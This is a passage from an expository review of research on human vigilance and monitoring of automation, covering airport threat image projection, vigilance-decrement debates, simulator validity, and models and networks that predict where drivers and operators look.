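Airports raise the event rate in the workplace through threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the machine shows the screener a message after a hit or if the screener fails to respond within a set time. If the screener reports a threat where the machine hasn't inserted one, the screener sees a message that no image was inserted and has to deal with a possible real threat.

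Airports typically insert fake threat images into the X-rays of 1–4% of bags. At 2%, a screener sees 20 fake threats in 1,000 bags, so the airport can measure detection during ordinary work without waiting for a real threat. The screener knows that some threats are fake, but not which ones.

The hit rate on inserted images works well for comparing large groups or different times in a shift. It is less precise for one person over a short period. A screener who detects 16 of 20 inserted images has a hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

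Inserting false threat images also changes the performance it is meant to measure. If real threats appear in fewer than one bag in a million, inserting false ones into one bag in 50 makes threats at least 20,000 times as common. Screeners probably search more carefully as a result, which is good for passengers but means the hit rate overstates how well they would do without the inserted images. They may also learn to recognize the stored pictures, which wouldn't help them with an unfamiliar weapon.

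Inserting extra targets may not be a good remedy for missed ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect of rarity, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each image.

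The same method could work for some of the systems covered earlier. Anthropic used it when it replaced a coding agent's permission request with a dangerous command. A company could also insert a recorded fault into a remote supervisor's video feed, as long as the supervisor's response couldn't affect a real vehicle. Testing drivers this way safely would be much harder, because a driver who swerves to avoid a fake hazard may crash.

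### The dispute over vigilance at work

Mackworth's observers missed more signals after the first half-hour, but their task, watching a featureless clock, was not one an employer would assign. In a 1987 article, Robert Mackie asked whether vigilance research was "ready for countermeasures" and questioned how well its laboratory findings applied to real operations.

Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of forcing people to monitor. In his view, someone who has to watch a dull display for a long time sensibly responds by putting less effort into the task. Hancock compares the decrement to an iatrogenic disease, one caused by medical treatment, and holds the designers of such work responsible rather than the observers.

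The decline in accuracy during a long task can be reversible. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall describe an experiment in which participants' accuracy fell, then returned to its starting level when the experimenters told them that the remaining time depended on how well they did. The participants had evidently still been able to do the task but had lacked a reason to.

Field observations of nuclear plant operators, published in 2000 by Mumaw, who also ran the 747 study, and three colleagues, give a different kind of support. The researchers found that the operators' main difficulty was picking out what mattered from many changing readings and alarms, rather than spotting a faint signal on a quiet display. The operators worked actively at this, for instance by adjusting displays and alarms to make important changes stand out, whereas Mackworth's observers couldn't change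 anything about their clock. However, the study describes how operators monitor and doesn't measure how many faults they miss in the eighth hour of a shift.

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), however, argue that sustained attention has limits everywhere. They point to declines in attention among lifeguards and people watching security cameras. They write that when researchers look closely, attention fluctuates and declines even in the best counterexamples, such as elite soldiers who stay vigilant for longer than usual and experienced meditators whose minds wander less. Drugs such as modafinil can reduce the decline, but Sharpe and Tyndall regard this as managing the limit rather than removing it.

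In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) review occupational studies of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding tasks in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. They acknowledge Mackie's argument and the nuclear plant observations, but reply that the limits are real even if experience and good working conditions lessen their effects. They also concede that nobody has proved that attention has a fixed upper limit.

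Their evidence is weaker than it appears. They report that time on task often explained more than 70% of the variance in performance, but the statistic they use, partial eta squared, leaves out stable differences between people. If everyone's score in a study fell from 90% to 88%, partial eta squared would be 100%, even though performance had barely changed. They also cite a 1995 paper by Sarter and David Woods to support their claim that nuclear operators disengage over time, but that paper is mainly about airline pilots and autopilot modes.

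Inserted threats are a better test, because they measure how people perform in their own job. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security work, describes a study that used this method with working airport screeners. When the workload was high, their hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. This suggests that the decrement also occurs outside laboratories. The initial drop was much smaller than the roughly ten percentage points Mackworth's observers lost after half an hour, but a fair comparison would need figures for the same length of watch.

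The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how their performance changes over time, so the limit could be too short or too long.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because people can have limited attention, as Sharpe and Tyndall say, and still lose most of their performance in a long watch because the job gives them no reason to keep trying, as Hancock says. To find out how much each factor contributes, researchers could let some operators choose when to watch and when to take breaks, while others follow a fixed schedule with the same total watching time. If Hancock is right, most of the decline should disappear in the first group.

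The best reply to Hancock is that automation keeps creating the artificial task he objects to. Someone who must watch a car that almost never fails is doing much the same enforced monitoring as Mackworth's observers. The decline in vigilance would then matter in practice, even if it occurs only because designers gave people such work. Hancock's advice that designers stop creating these jobs would still be sound.

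### Starting in natural settings

Most attention researchers start with a simple task and hope that the processes they isolate work the same way elsewhere. The psychologist Alan Kingstone and his colleagues think it is risky to assume this, because attention depends so much on the situation. They propose first observing what people do in ordinary life and then using experiments to explain it. They call this approach cognitive ethology, after the field that studies animals in their natural surroundings.

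A 2011 study recorded where people looked in a waiting room. They often looked at a stranger on a video screen but seldom at a stranger sitting in the room, presumably because a real person can notice being stared at. A researcher who had used only videos would have overestimated how much people look at strangers in person.

Researchers have a strong reason to observe operators before running an experiment when they don't know what operators do if left to act as they choose. The Tesla study recorded drivers moving the steering wheel with a knee to dismiss a reminder. An experimenter who told participants to keep their hands on the wheel would probably never have seen this, and so wouldn't have tested whether a reminder could prevent it.

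In operational studies, researchers can't control all the conditions that might affect behaviour, because drivers choose for themselves when to switch on the automation. Observing drivers for longer doesn't solve this. Researchers need an experiment to show that a particular reminder causes a particular behaviour, for example by randomly giving half of the drivers a different version of the reminder.

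Natural observation is also a poor way to study how people respond to rare failures, as the 20,000-hour calculation shows. A sensible programme would use it to learn how operators spend their time, then build an experiment around the situations that seem dangerous. Researchers would still have to check whether the result holds in the workplace.

### Whether the direction or the size carries over

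Researchers who compare results from a driving simulator with results on the road distinguish two kinds of validity, as G. J. Blaauw did in 1982. A simulator has relative validity if an effect goes in the same direction as on the road, and absolute validity if the effect is also the same size.

In a hypothetical example, a new display raises the share of glances longer than two seconds from 4% to 8% in a simulator and from 10% to 20% on the road. The simulator correctly shows that the display is worse, so it has relative validity. It lacks absolute validity because the display adds 4 percentage points in the simulator and 10 on the road. Because the share doubles in both places, researchers need to state whether they are comparing differences or ratios.

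A fair test uses the same measure in both settings. In 2010, Ying Wang, Bruce Mehler and colleagues at MIT compared three ways of entering an address into a car's navigation system: a keypad, a touch screen and a rotary controller. One group of drivers used them on real roads and another used them in a simulator, following a similar procedure. Measures of visual attention matched closely between the two settings. Driving measures mostly didn't differ between the three devices, so they weren't useful for testing the simulator.

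The study is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce how drivers divide their glances during a set task. However, the researchers told drivers when to enter an address in both settings. On an ordinary trip, a driver can wait for a red light, ask a passenger to do it or skip it. The study therefore can't show whether a simulator reproduces how often drivers choose to take their eyes off the road.

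Kingstone and his colleagues made a similar comparison outside driving. They recorded people's gaze as they walked across a university campus to buy coffee, then showed them first-person videos of such a walk in the laboratory. In both settings, people looked often at other pedestrians and the path, but they looked at nearby pedestrians more often on video than in person. The laboratory results matched what attracts attention in general but differed in some details. The difference for nearby pedestrians would matter to anyone studying how drivers watch people at a crossing.

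The two takeover studies described earlier, one in a simulator and one with Super Cruise on real highways, also found effects in the same direction. The sizes of those effects aren't comparable, because the simulator study measured time against a manual-driving baseline, while the road study compared the number of glances in the ten seconds before and after the takeover request.

Relative validity is enough for many design decisions. A company choosing between two displays needs to know which one draws the operator's eyes away longer, and a simulator can often show that. Deciding how many vehicles one person may supervise, or how long a driver may look away before a warning, requires absolute validity. The Coventry estimate of five to seven cars, for example, could be off by several cars for paid staff on an eight-hour shift.

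## Models that predict where operators will look

A company planning a control room where each person supervises six vehicles may not have any operators to record yet, but it could use a model to estimate where they will look. How useful the estimate is depends on what the company wants to know, because a model can predict quite well where operators look on average and still be wrong about a single glance or whether someone will miss an event.

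### What a model can predict, and how to score it

Many models predict dwell shares, for instance that the hospital operator will spend 50% of the time looking at robot A's gripper feed. Others predict how long each glance lasts and when the operator will look back. A few predict whether the operator will notice a given event in time, such as the tray starting to tip.

Researchers often score predicted dwell shares by their correlation with the observed ones, r, or by its square, R², which is the proportion of the variation that the prediction accounts for. In this invented example, a model predicts where a driver looks:

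| | Road | Instruments | Mirrors | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Predicted | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The correlation is 0.99, but the model underestimates the driver's time on the road by 30 percentage points, predicts four times the actual time on the phone and doesn't distinguish between the last three areas. It correctly predicts only that drivers look mostly at the road, which is obvious without a model. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of how large they are. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), an average error that gives extra weight to large misses, is 18 percentage points here, which shows how inaccurate the predictions are.

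High correlations can also arise by chance when there are few areas. Two unrelated sets of four random numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about one time in 20, and two sets of three do about one time in seven. Recording more people doesn't help much, because averaging over 100 drivers still gives only one point per area.

Average glance length can obscure the long glances that matter. The average is 1 second if every glance away from the road lasts 1 second, but also if 95% of glances last 0.8 seconds and 5% last 4.8 seconds. A useful score therefore covers the whole distribution, for instance by comparing the predicted and observed shares of glances longer than 2 seconds.

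A model of noticing estimates the probability that an operator will notice an event. Researchers can check it by taking all the events with a predicted chance of about 70% and seeing whether people noticed about 70% of them. The percentage of correct predictions is a poor score for such a model, because if operators notice 95% of events, a program that always predicts "noticed" is right 95% of the time without ever identifying a miss.

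Noticing is also harder to predict because looking at something isn't always enough to notice it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews a decade of research on drivers and describes experiments in which drivers missed changes to traffic signs even though they knew to look for them.

### Who sets the numbers in SEEV

The SEEV model scores each area by its salience, effort, expectancy and value. In NASA's MIDAS program, an analyst supplies the ratings for all of these except effort. Gore and colleagues offer four levels for the expectancy of each area and for its relevance to each task. With four areas and one task, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, ways to fill in these ratings, even with the weights fixed. But the four areas' shares of dwell time contain only three independent numbers, because they add up to 100%.

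An analyst who already knows where people looked can therefore usually find ratings that fit. The fit is a real prediction only if the ratings were written down beforehand. A published fit means little until readers know who chose the ratings and whether they had seen the gaze data.

The older method in MIDAS used a table in which an experienced commercial pilot had entered the probability of looking at each area in each phase of flight. For example, the simulated captain looked through the left front window with a probability of 5% during descent and 90% during landing. The table reproduces a scan that an expert already knows, but it can't predict where pilots would look when given a new display, so Gore and colleagues added SEEV. They write that earlier studies had validated SEEV extensively, but they don't compare their simulated pilots' gaze with real pilots' gaze. Their paper is therefore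 evidence that SEEV can run inside a cockpit simulation, not that it is accurate there.

Steelman and colleagues report that tests on supervisory tasks support both SEEV and N-SEEV, its extension for predicting noticing. Some participants only monitored displays, and others had additional tasks. They conclude that the models predict performance well enough to help designers narrow down a set of possible layouts. Narrowing the set requires only that the models rank the layouts correctly. Wickens, who developed SEEV with his colleagues, was one of the paper's three authors, so favourable results from other groups would strengthen the evidence considerably.

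Other groups' laboratory results are more mixed. Byrne and Kirlik's result in favour of adding the terms is fairly convincing, because they measured their inputs, which left less room for adjustment. In the later Delft experiment, however, students' preference for fast dials nearly disappeared when a window hid the other dials. The bandwidths hadn't changed, so an analyst who used bandwidth for expectancy and left out salience would have predicted the same looks with and without the window.

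In driving, several findings in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's review support the direction of SEEV's terms. Drivers look at the speedometer more often when keeping to a speed takes priority over following the car ahead, as the value term implies. They search about as widely from side to side at night as by day, which suggests that salience isn't their main guide, since darkness removes much of it. But neither finding shows how large the weights should be. Kotseruba and Tsotsos consider it an open question how drivers' goals and the salience of the scene combine.

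N-SEEV is especially weak at predicting what happens when people look at an event without noticing it. If the model counts an event as noticed once the eye lands on it, its predictions would have been badly wrong for the 747 pilots, who almost never noticed the planted mode errors they looked at. The minimum looking time in MIDAS would correct this error only for pilots who glanced too briefly.

### A model that learns when to look back

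Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, don't rate areas at all. Their model learns by trial and error how to divide its looks between the road and a search task on the car's screen. This method is called reinforcement learning, because the program receives rewards and penalties and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most. The model consists of three such programs. One drives, one searches the screen, and a supervisor decides which of the two gets the eyes. A look away from the road goes like this:

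1. While the eyes are on the road, the driving program receives the car's position with a small error.
2. When the eyes move to the screen, the driving program has to estimate the position from what it last saw. It can't foresee the small random errors in the steering, and its sense of time is imprecise, so the estimate drifts away from the truth.
3. The driving program's forecast of its future points falls as this uncertainty grows. It loses a point for every tenth of a second off the road. During training, the researchers blinded it for random periods of 0.2 to 5 seconds, and it learned that uncertainty tends to lead to lost points.
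4. The search program's forecast rises as it gets closer to finishing.
5. The supervisor receives only these two forecasts and the information about which task has the eyes. It has learned when to switch to earn the most points overall, with driving points counting five times. Each switch takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car moves unseen.
6. Once the eyes are back on the road, the driving program combines its estimate with what it now sees. It may need several observations before it is sure of its position again.

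The uncertainty grows by a simple rule. If u is the present uncertainty about the car's position, m the noise in its movement and k the noise in the driver's sense of time, then a tenth of a second later the uncertainty is:

√(u² + m² + k²)

If m and k stay the same and u starts near zero, uncertainty grows with the square root of time, so a 2-second look leaves twice as much uncertainty as a half-second look. This is the same idea as Senders's conditional sampling, in which an old reading gradually becomes useless. But Senders had to choose a rule for when to look again, whereas the supervisor in this model learns one.

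An invented example shows how lane-centring changes the result. Suppose each half-second spent looking at the screen gains the driver 1.2 points on the search task. The expected loss on the driving task is 0.5 points for the first half-second away from the road, 1.0 for the second, 1.5 for the third, and so on. The driver scores best by looking back after 1 second, because the third half-second would lose more points than it gains. If lane-centring halves these losses to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25, the driver scores best by looking back after 2 seconds.

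The model behaves similarly. When lane-centring is on, the driving program's estimate of the car's position is still uncertain, but errors have milder consequences, so the program's forecast falls more slowly and the supervisor looks away for longer. Jokinen and colleagues describe this learned tolerance of uncertainty as the driver's trust in automation.

This trust is very well informed, though, because the program has practised with the lane-centring system until it has learned how often the system lets the car drift. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, such a driver can't be complacent, because its looks are close to optimal for the simulated world. But that world has no other traffic, and the only driving mistakes penalised in it are leaving the road and keeping the wrong speed. A driver who followed the model's strategy could be safe in the simulation but hit a car stopped in the lane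 on a real road.

### How well the model fits

Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people who had driven a simulator at 60 or 120 km/h while searching a display for a target. The display held six or nine items, and the target was either present or absent, so with the two speeds there were eight conditions.

| | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a look at the display | 0.89 | 0.11 |
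| Number of looks per task | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Time to finish the task | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Distance from the centre of the lane | 0.53 | 0.39 |

They adjusted the model's noise settings using these same data, so the table shows that the model can reproduce the results, not that it predicted them. They also didn't systematically test how much the fit depends on the settings.

They then compared the model with data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars, which employees also used for commuting and leisure. The records cover 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use from 7,511 trips between February 2022 and February 2023. This is a much better test, because the model had to predict, without retuning, how long people looked at the screen in everyday driving, with and without lane-centring. In both the model and the data, looks at the screen got shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane-centring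 on.

R² was 0.97, but it was calculated from only six averages, for three speed ranges, each with and without lane-centring. The RMSE was 1.7. If the RMSE is in seconds, as the glance durations are, the error is large, because a car at 30 metres per second travels 51 metres in that time.

The model also predicted looks that were too long with lane-centring and too short without it, so it exaggerated the effect of the automation. Jokinen and colleagues call these differences slight and expect some of them, because the real drivers had to watch for other traffic and sometimes pedestrians. Adaptive cruise control was on whenever lane-centring was, so the data can't show how much of the real effect came from the automated steering.

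The result therefore supports using the model to predict the direction in which looks will change, but using the model to decide how long a driver may look away before a warning would be risky. The result also covers only drivers who are already using the screen, and the model can't predict whether automation will lead other drivers to start using it.

### Describing glances with a fitted curve

A statistical model can describe glances without explaining why people look away. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando, Victor and Dozza (2020) fitted curves to the glances of 16 Volvo drivers in Sweden. They studied visual time-sharing, in which a driver repeatedly looks away from the road and back. They defined an episode as at least three looks away, with no more than 3 seconds of looking at the road between one and the next.

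The model describes the lengths of looks away with a log-normal curve, which has many short looks and a long tail of rare, lengthy ones. It lets each driver's typical look differ from the group's, but pulls the estimate for a driver with little data towards the group's. Because the model is Bayesian, it also gives a range of plausible values for every quantity it estimates, which helps engineers simulate many possible drivers.

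The median look away lasted 0.83 seconds in manual driving and 0.85 seconds with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping on. The median with automation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 seconds shorter than in manual driving to 0.12 seconds longer. The curves imply about 4% of looks away lasted more than 2 seconds in manual driving and about 5% with automation. Morando and colleagues conclude that automation made little difference. But only two drivers appear in both groups, so differences between drivers could have hidden an effect of automation or been mistaken for one.

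The fitted values also imply that a monitoring system that learned each driver's habits would still predict the length of the next look poorly. In manual driving, about 95% of drivers should have a median look between 0.67 and 1.03 seconds, but a typical driver's single looks range from about 0.3 to 2.2 seconds. On the model's logarithmic scale, differences between drivers account for only about 5% of the variation in look length. That estimate comes from seven people, and the true share could plausibly be as high as 15%, but even that would leave most of the variation unexplained.

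Looks away from the road were about as long during time-sharing as in routine driving. The clearest difference was that drivers spent about 50% of the time looking at the road during time-sharing, compared with about 80% in routine driving. Part of this difference follows from the definition of time-sharing, since an episode can't contain a look at the road longer than 3 seconds. But the findings suggest that a warning based on the length of a single look away will miss much time-sharing, as Ford's timer did.

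A curve like this describes only the conditions in which its data were collected, in this case straight roads in daylight, at speeds above 60 km/h, with no vehicle within 50 metres. In an earlier analysis of the same field test, Morando and colleagues found that glances depend on light and on whether there is a car ahead. Among the Tesla drivers described earlier, 22% of glances down or to the centre of the dashboard lasted more than 2 seconds. The cars, the screens and the moments sampled all differed from those in the Volvo test, and an engineer could not have predicted from the Volvo curve how much difference that would make.

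### Networks that predict gaze from video

A neural network can learn to predict where drivers will look from video of the road, without anyone defining areas of interest. For each frame, it produces a gaze map that gives every point a probability of attracting a fixation.

To train the network, researchers need maps of where people looked. *DiffAttn* (2026) describes the usual method of marking each fixation as a dot on the frame and blurring the dots into a smooth map. Training then adjusts the network until its predicted maps resemble these.

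Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, trained an early network of this kind on more than 500,000 frames recorded from people wearing eye-tracking glasses while driving real cars. The network combined the video with information about motion and what each part of the scene was. They found that drivers share several patterns of attention, which the network could reproduce "to some extent".

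Gaze data from people who are driving is uncommon. In *CoCAtt*, Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues (2021) compared four widely used public datasets of driver gaze and found that only Palazzi's, which has about six hours of gaze data, was recorded while people drove. Participants in the other three watched videos in a laboratory and imagined they were driving. None of the four included gaze from people supervising an automated car.

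Shen and colleagues therefore recorded 11 people in a driving simulator, for 6.6 hours of manual driving and 5.2 hours with an autopilot. In the autopilot sessions, participants kept their hands on the wheel and were told to be ready to take over, but they couldn't do so. They also didn't know which way the car would turn. This is closer to supervision than watching a video is, though a real operator has more reason to look for trouble because they can intervene.

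In a supplement, Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues (2022) trained two existing networks, BDD-A and DR(eye)VE, on each kind of gaze and tested them on both. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect map and rises as the map gives less probability to the places where people looked:

| Trained on | Tested on | BDD-A, intersections | BDD-A, lane-following | DR(eye)VE, intersections | DR(eye)VE, lane-following |
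|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Autopilot | 2.07 | 1.46 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| Manual | Autopilot | 2.22 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 1.77 |
| Manual | Manual | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
| Autopilot | Manual | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.77 |

Gaze was harder to predict when people supervised the autopilot than when they drove manually. With matching training data, the average score was 1.91 for autopilot gaze and 1.56 for manual gaze. Shen and colleagues suggest that people look at more of the scene when they don't know what the car will do next. That would be sensible, but it would also make any single prediction of their gaze less accurate.

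They also conclude that networks trained on autopilot gaze transfer better to manual driving than the reverse. The table doesn't clearly support this, because manual gaze is easier for any network to predict. A fairer comparison is with a network trained on the kind of gaze being predicted. Compared with that, training on manual gaze worsened the average score for predicting autopilot gaze by 0.09, and training on autopilot gaze worsened the average score for predicting manual gaze by 0.14. In two of the eight comparisons, training on the other kind of gaze didn't worsen the score. With 11 participants, these differences are too small to favour either direction.

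Predictions improved more clearly when Shen and colleagues gave their networks information about the driver's planned turn or whether the driver was distracted. A driver turning left, for example, is more likely to check for cars coming from the right, and a video of the road ahead may not show the turn until it has begun.

Some recent systems have similar names but measure current attention instead of predicting it. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) uses pictures of the driver's face and the road to identify the object the driver is looking at. In real driving, it identified the right object 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the older method of estimating a point of gaze and then finding the nearest object. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) also identifies a target for each frame. A driver monitoring system could use such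 methods to check whether someone has looked at a particular pedestrian, but at 60% accuracy it would often be wrong.

### Correcting an operator's gaze during the task

Software can compare where an operator is looking with where they should be looking, and step in when the two differ. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tried this with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, with three uncrewed aircraft searching for missiles. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked at critical changes, such as the loss of an aircraft. To avoid clutter, the display added a message, a change of colour or a flashing box only if they hadn't looked within 3 seconds.

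This system needs only a list of important events and a time limit. It reacts once the operator has missed the limit, without predicting gaze.

Every student did one mission with the cues and one without. Scores combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the late air strikes reported. They were higher with the cues (p = .013), but only students who did the mission without cues first clearly improved, while those who started with the cues scored about the same both times.

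Practice could explain this. If practice and the cues each add 10 points, students who start without cues gain 20 points in their second mission. Students who start with cues gain 10 points from practice but lose 10 when the cues disappear, so their scores stay the same. In that case, the cues did help. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may instead benefit from the cues only once they know the task. They recommend giving cues to one group and not to another, which would avoid the problem.

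It is also unclear how the cues worked. They had no significant effect on how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of the students said they hadn't noticed them. Jei and colleagues consider whether the cues influenced people unconsciously. A simpler possibility is that students read the messages without realising that their own gaze had triggered them. Students with cues looked at the convoy's health for a median of 13 seconds, compared with 19 for those without. However, this was one of only two significant differences in 16 comparisons of eye movements, and chance alone would produce about one.

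In Eijssen's (2021) master's thesis at Delft, *Guiding the Eye Using the SEEV Model and Gaze-Contingent Feedback*, twenty people monitored an automated vehicle while either reporting cars driving beside them or watching dials for crossings. The display gave them visual feedback when the share of time they spent looking at each area differed too much from what SEEV predicted.

With feedback, participants' dwell shares moved closer to the prediction, and they spread their looks more widely. But they got worse at the dial task and no better at reporting the cars. Eijssen takes the results as evidence that SEEV can predict attention. Only the sessions without feedback can test this claim, because the feedback pushed people to look where the model predicted they would.

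In the convoy mission, operators got help when they hadn't looked at something important that had happened, whereas in the Delft trial they got it when they strayed from an average. Straying may have been the right thing to do. For example, someone watching a pointer that is about to cross its limit should briefly ignore the average. A SEEV prediction may describe where skilled people look over several minutes but still be a poor guide to where an operator should look in the next second.

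### New tasks, individual operators and rare failures

| | New task or display | Individual operators | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEV and N-SEEV | Possible if an analyst can rate it beforehand | Possible with personal weights | Prediction depends heavily on how the terms combine |
| Model by Jokinen and colleagues | Possible if programmers can simulate it | Not tested | Easy to simulate, but the model learns their true rate |
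| Curves by Morando and colleagues | Needs new recordings | A spread around the group | Covers only routine driving |
| Gaze-map networks | Needs similar scenes in the training data | Mostly an average driver | Few examples to learn from |

A model built from logs of operators' behavior can sometimes predict how operators will behave with a new design if an analyst edits the logs. Crandall and Cummings did this in their study of people supervising simulated search robots. Their model predicts which robot an operator will help next by finding similar moments in the logs and copying what people did. To predict the effect of a new aid for finding cities on the map, they shortened the stretches of the logs in which operators had searched for a city. They had to measure the new search times separately, and they assumed that operators would otherwise choose robots as before.

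The same model needs far more data as teams grow. Each robot could be in one of 22 states, such as waiting for help or leaving the building. Two robots can be in 253 combinations of states, and eight robots in about 4.3 million. Sixteen people working for eight minutes provide only 7,680 seconds of data. The model's estimates were nearly perfect for small teams, but it slightly overestimated how many robots larger teams would lose. Crandall and Cummings attribute the overestimate to the shortage of data.

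None of these tests measured whether a model can predict where one particular operator will look on another day. For SEEV, one could fit the weights to a person's first session and test them on the second. The attention profiles that Zhou and colleagues collected might suggest which weights to vary. In the model by Jokinen and colleagues, one could vary how precisely a person keeps track of time, or how much they care about finishing the task. The Mercedes-Benz data can't be used to test predictions for individual operators because they contain no personal information.

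Whether one adds or multiplies SEEV's terms matters even more for rare failures than it did for the delivery vehicle's battery display. If a display has a value of 1 and an expectancy of 0.001, and the two terms are weighted equally, adding them gives a score of about 1, which predicts regular checks. Multiplying them gives 0.001, which predicts almost none. Researchers can't tell which version is right for rare failures from an experiment in which every display changes often.

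The reinforcement-learning model could simulate 20,000 hours of driving without anyone having to watch. But if its training included a failure every 1,000 hours, it would learn that rate, which a real driver has no way of knowing. It might be more realistic to train it with automation that never fails and then introduce a failure, so that the simulated driver is as unprepared as a person would be. Jokinen and colleagues didn't try this, and researchers would still need recordings of real drivers to see whether they behave the same way.

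Two of the datasets that Shen and colleagues compared consist of traffic accidents, so networks have some training data on emergencies. But the gaze data come from people who watched one accident video after another in a laboratory. These viewers had more reason to expect an accident than an operator who has gone many hours without an incident, so a network trained on their gaze will probably predict that operators look at a hazard sooner than they would.
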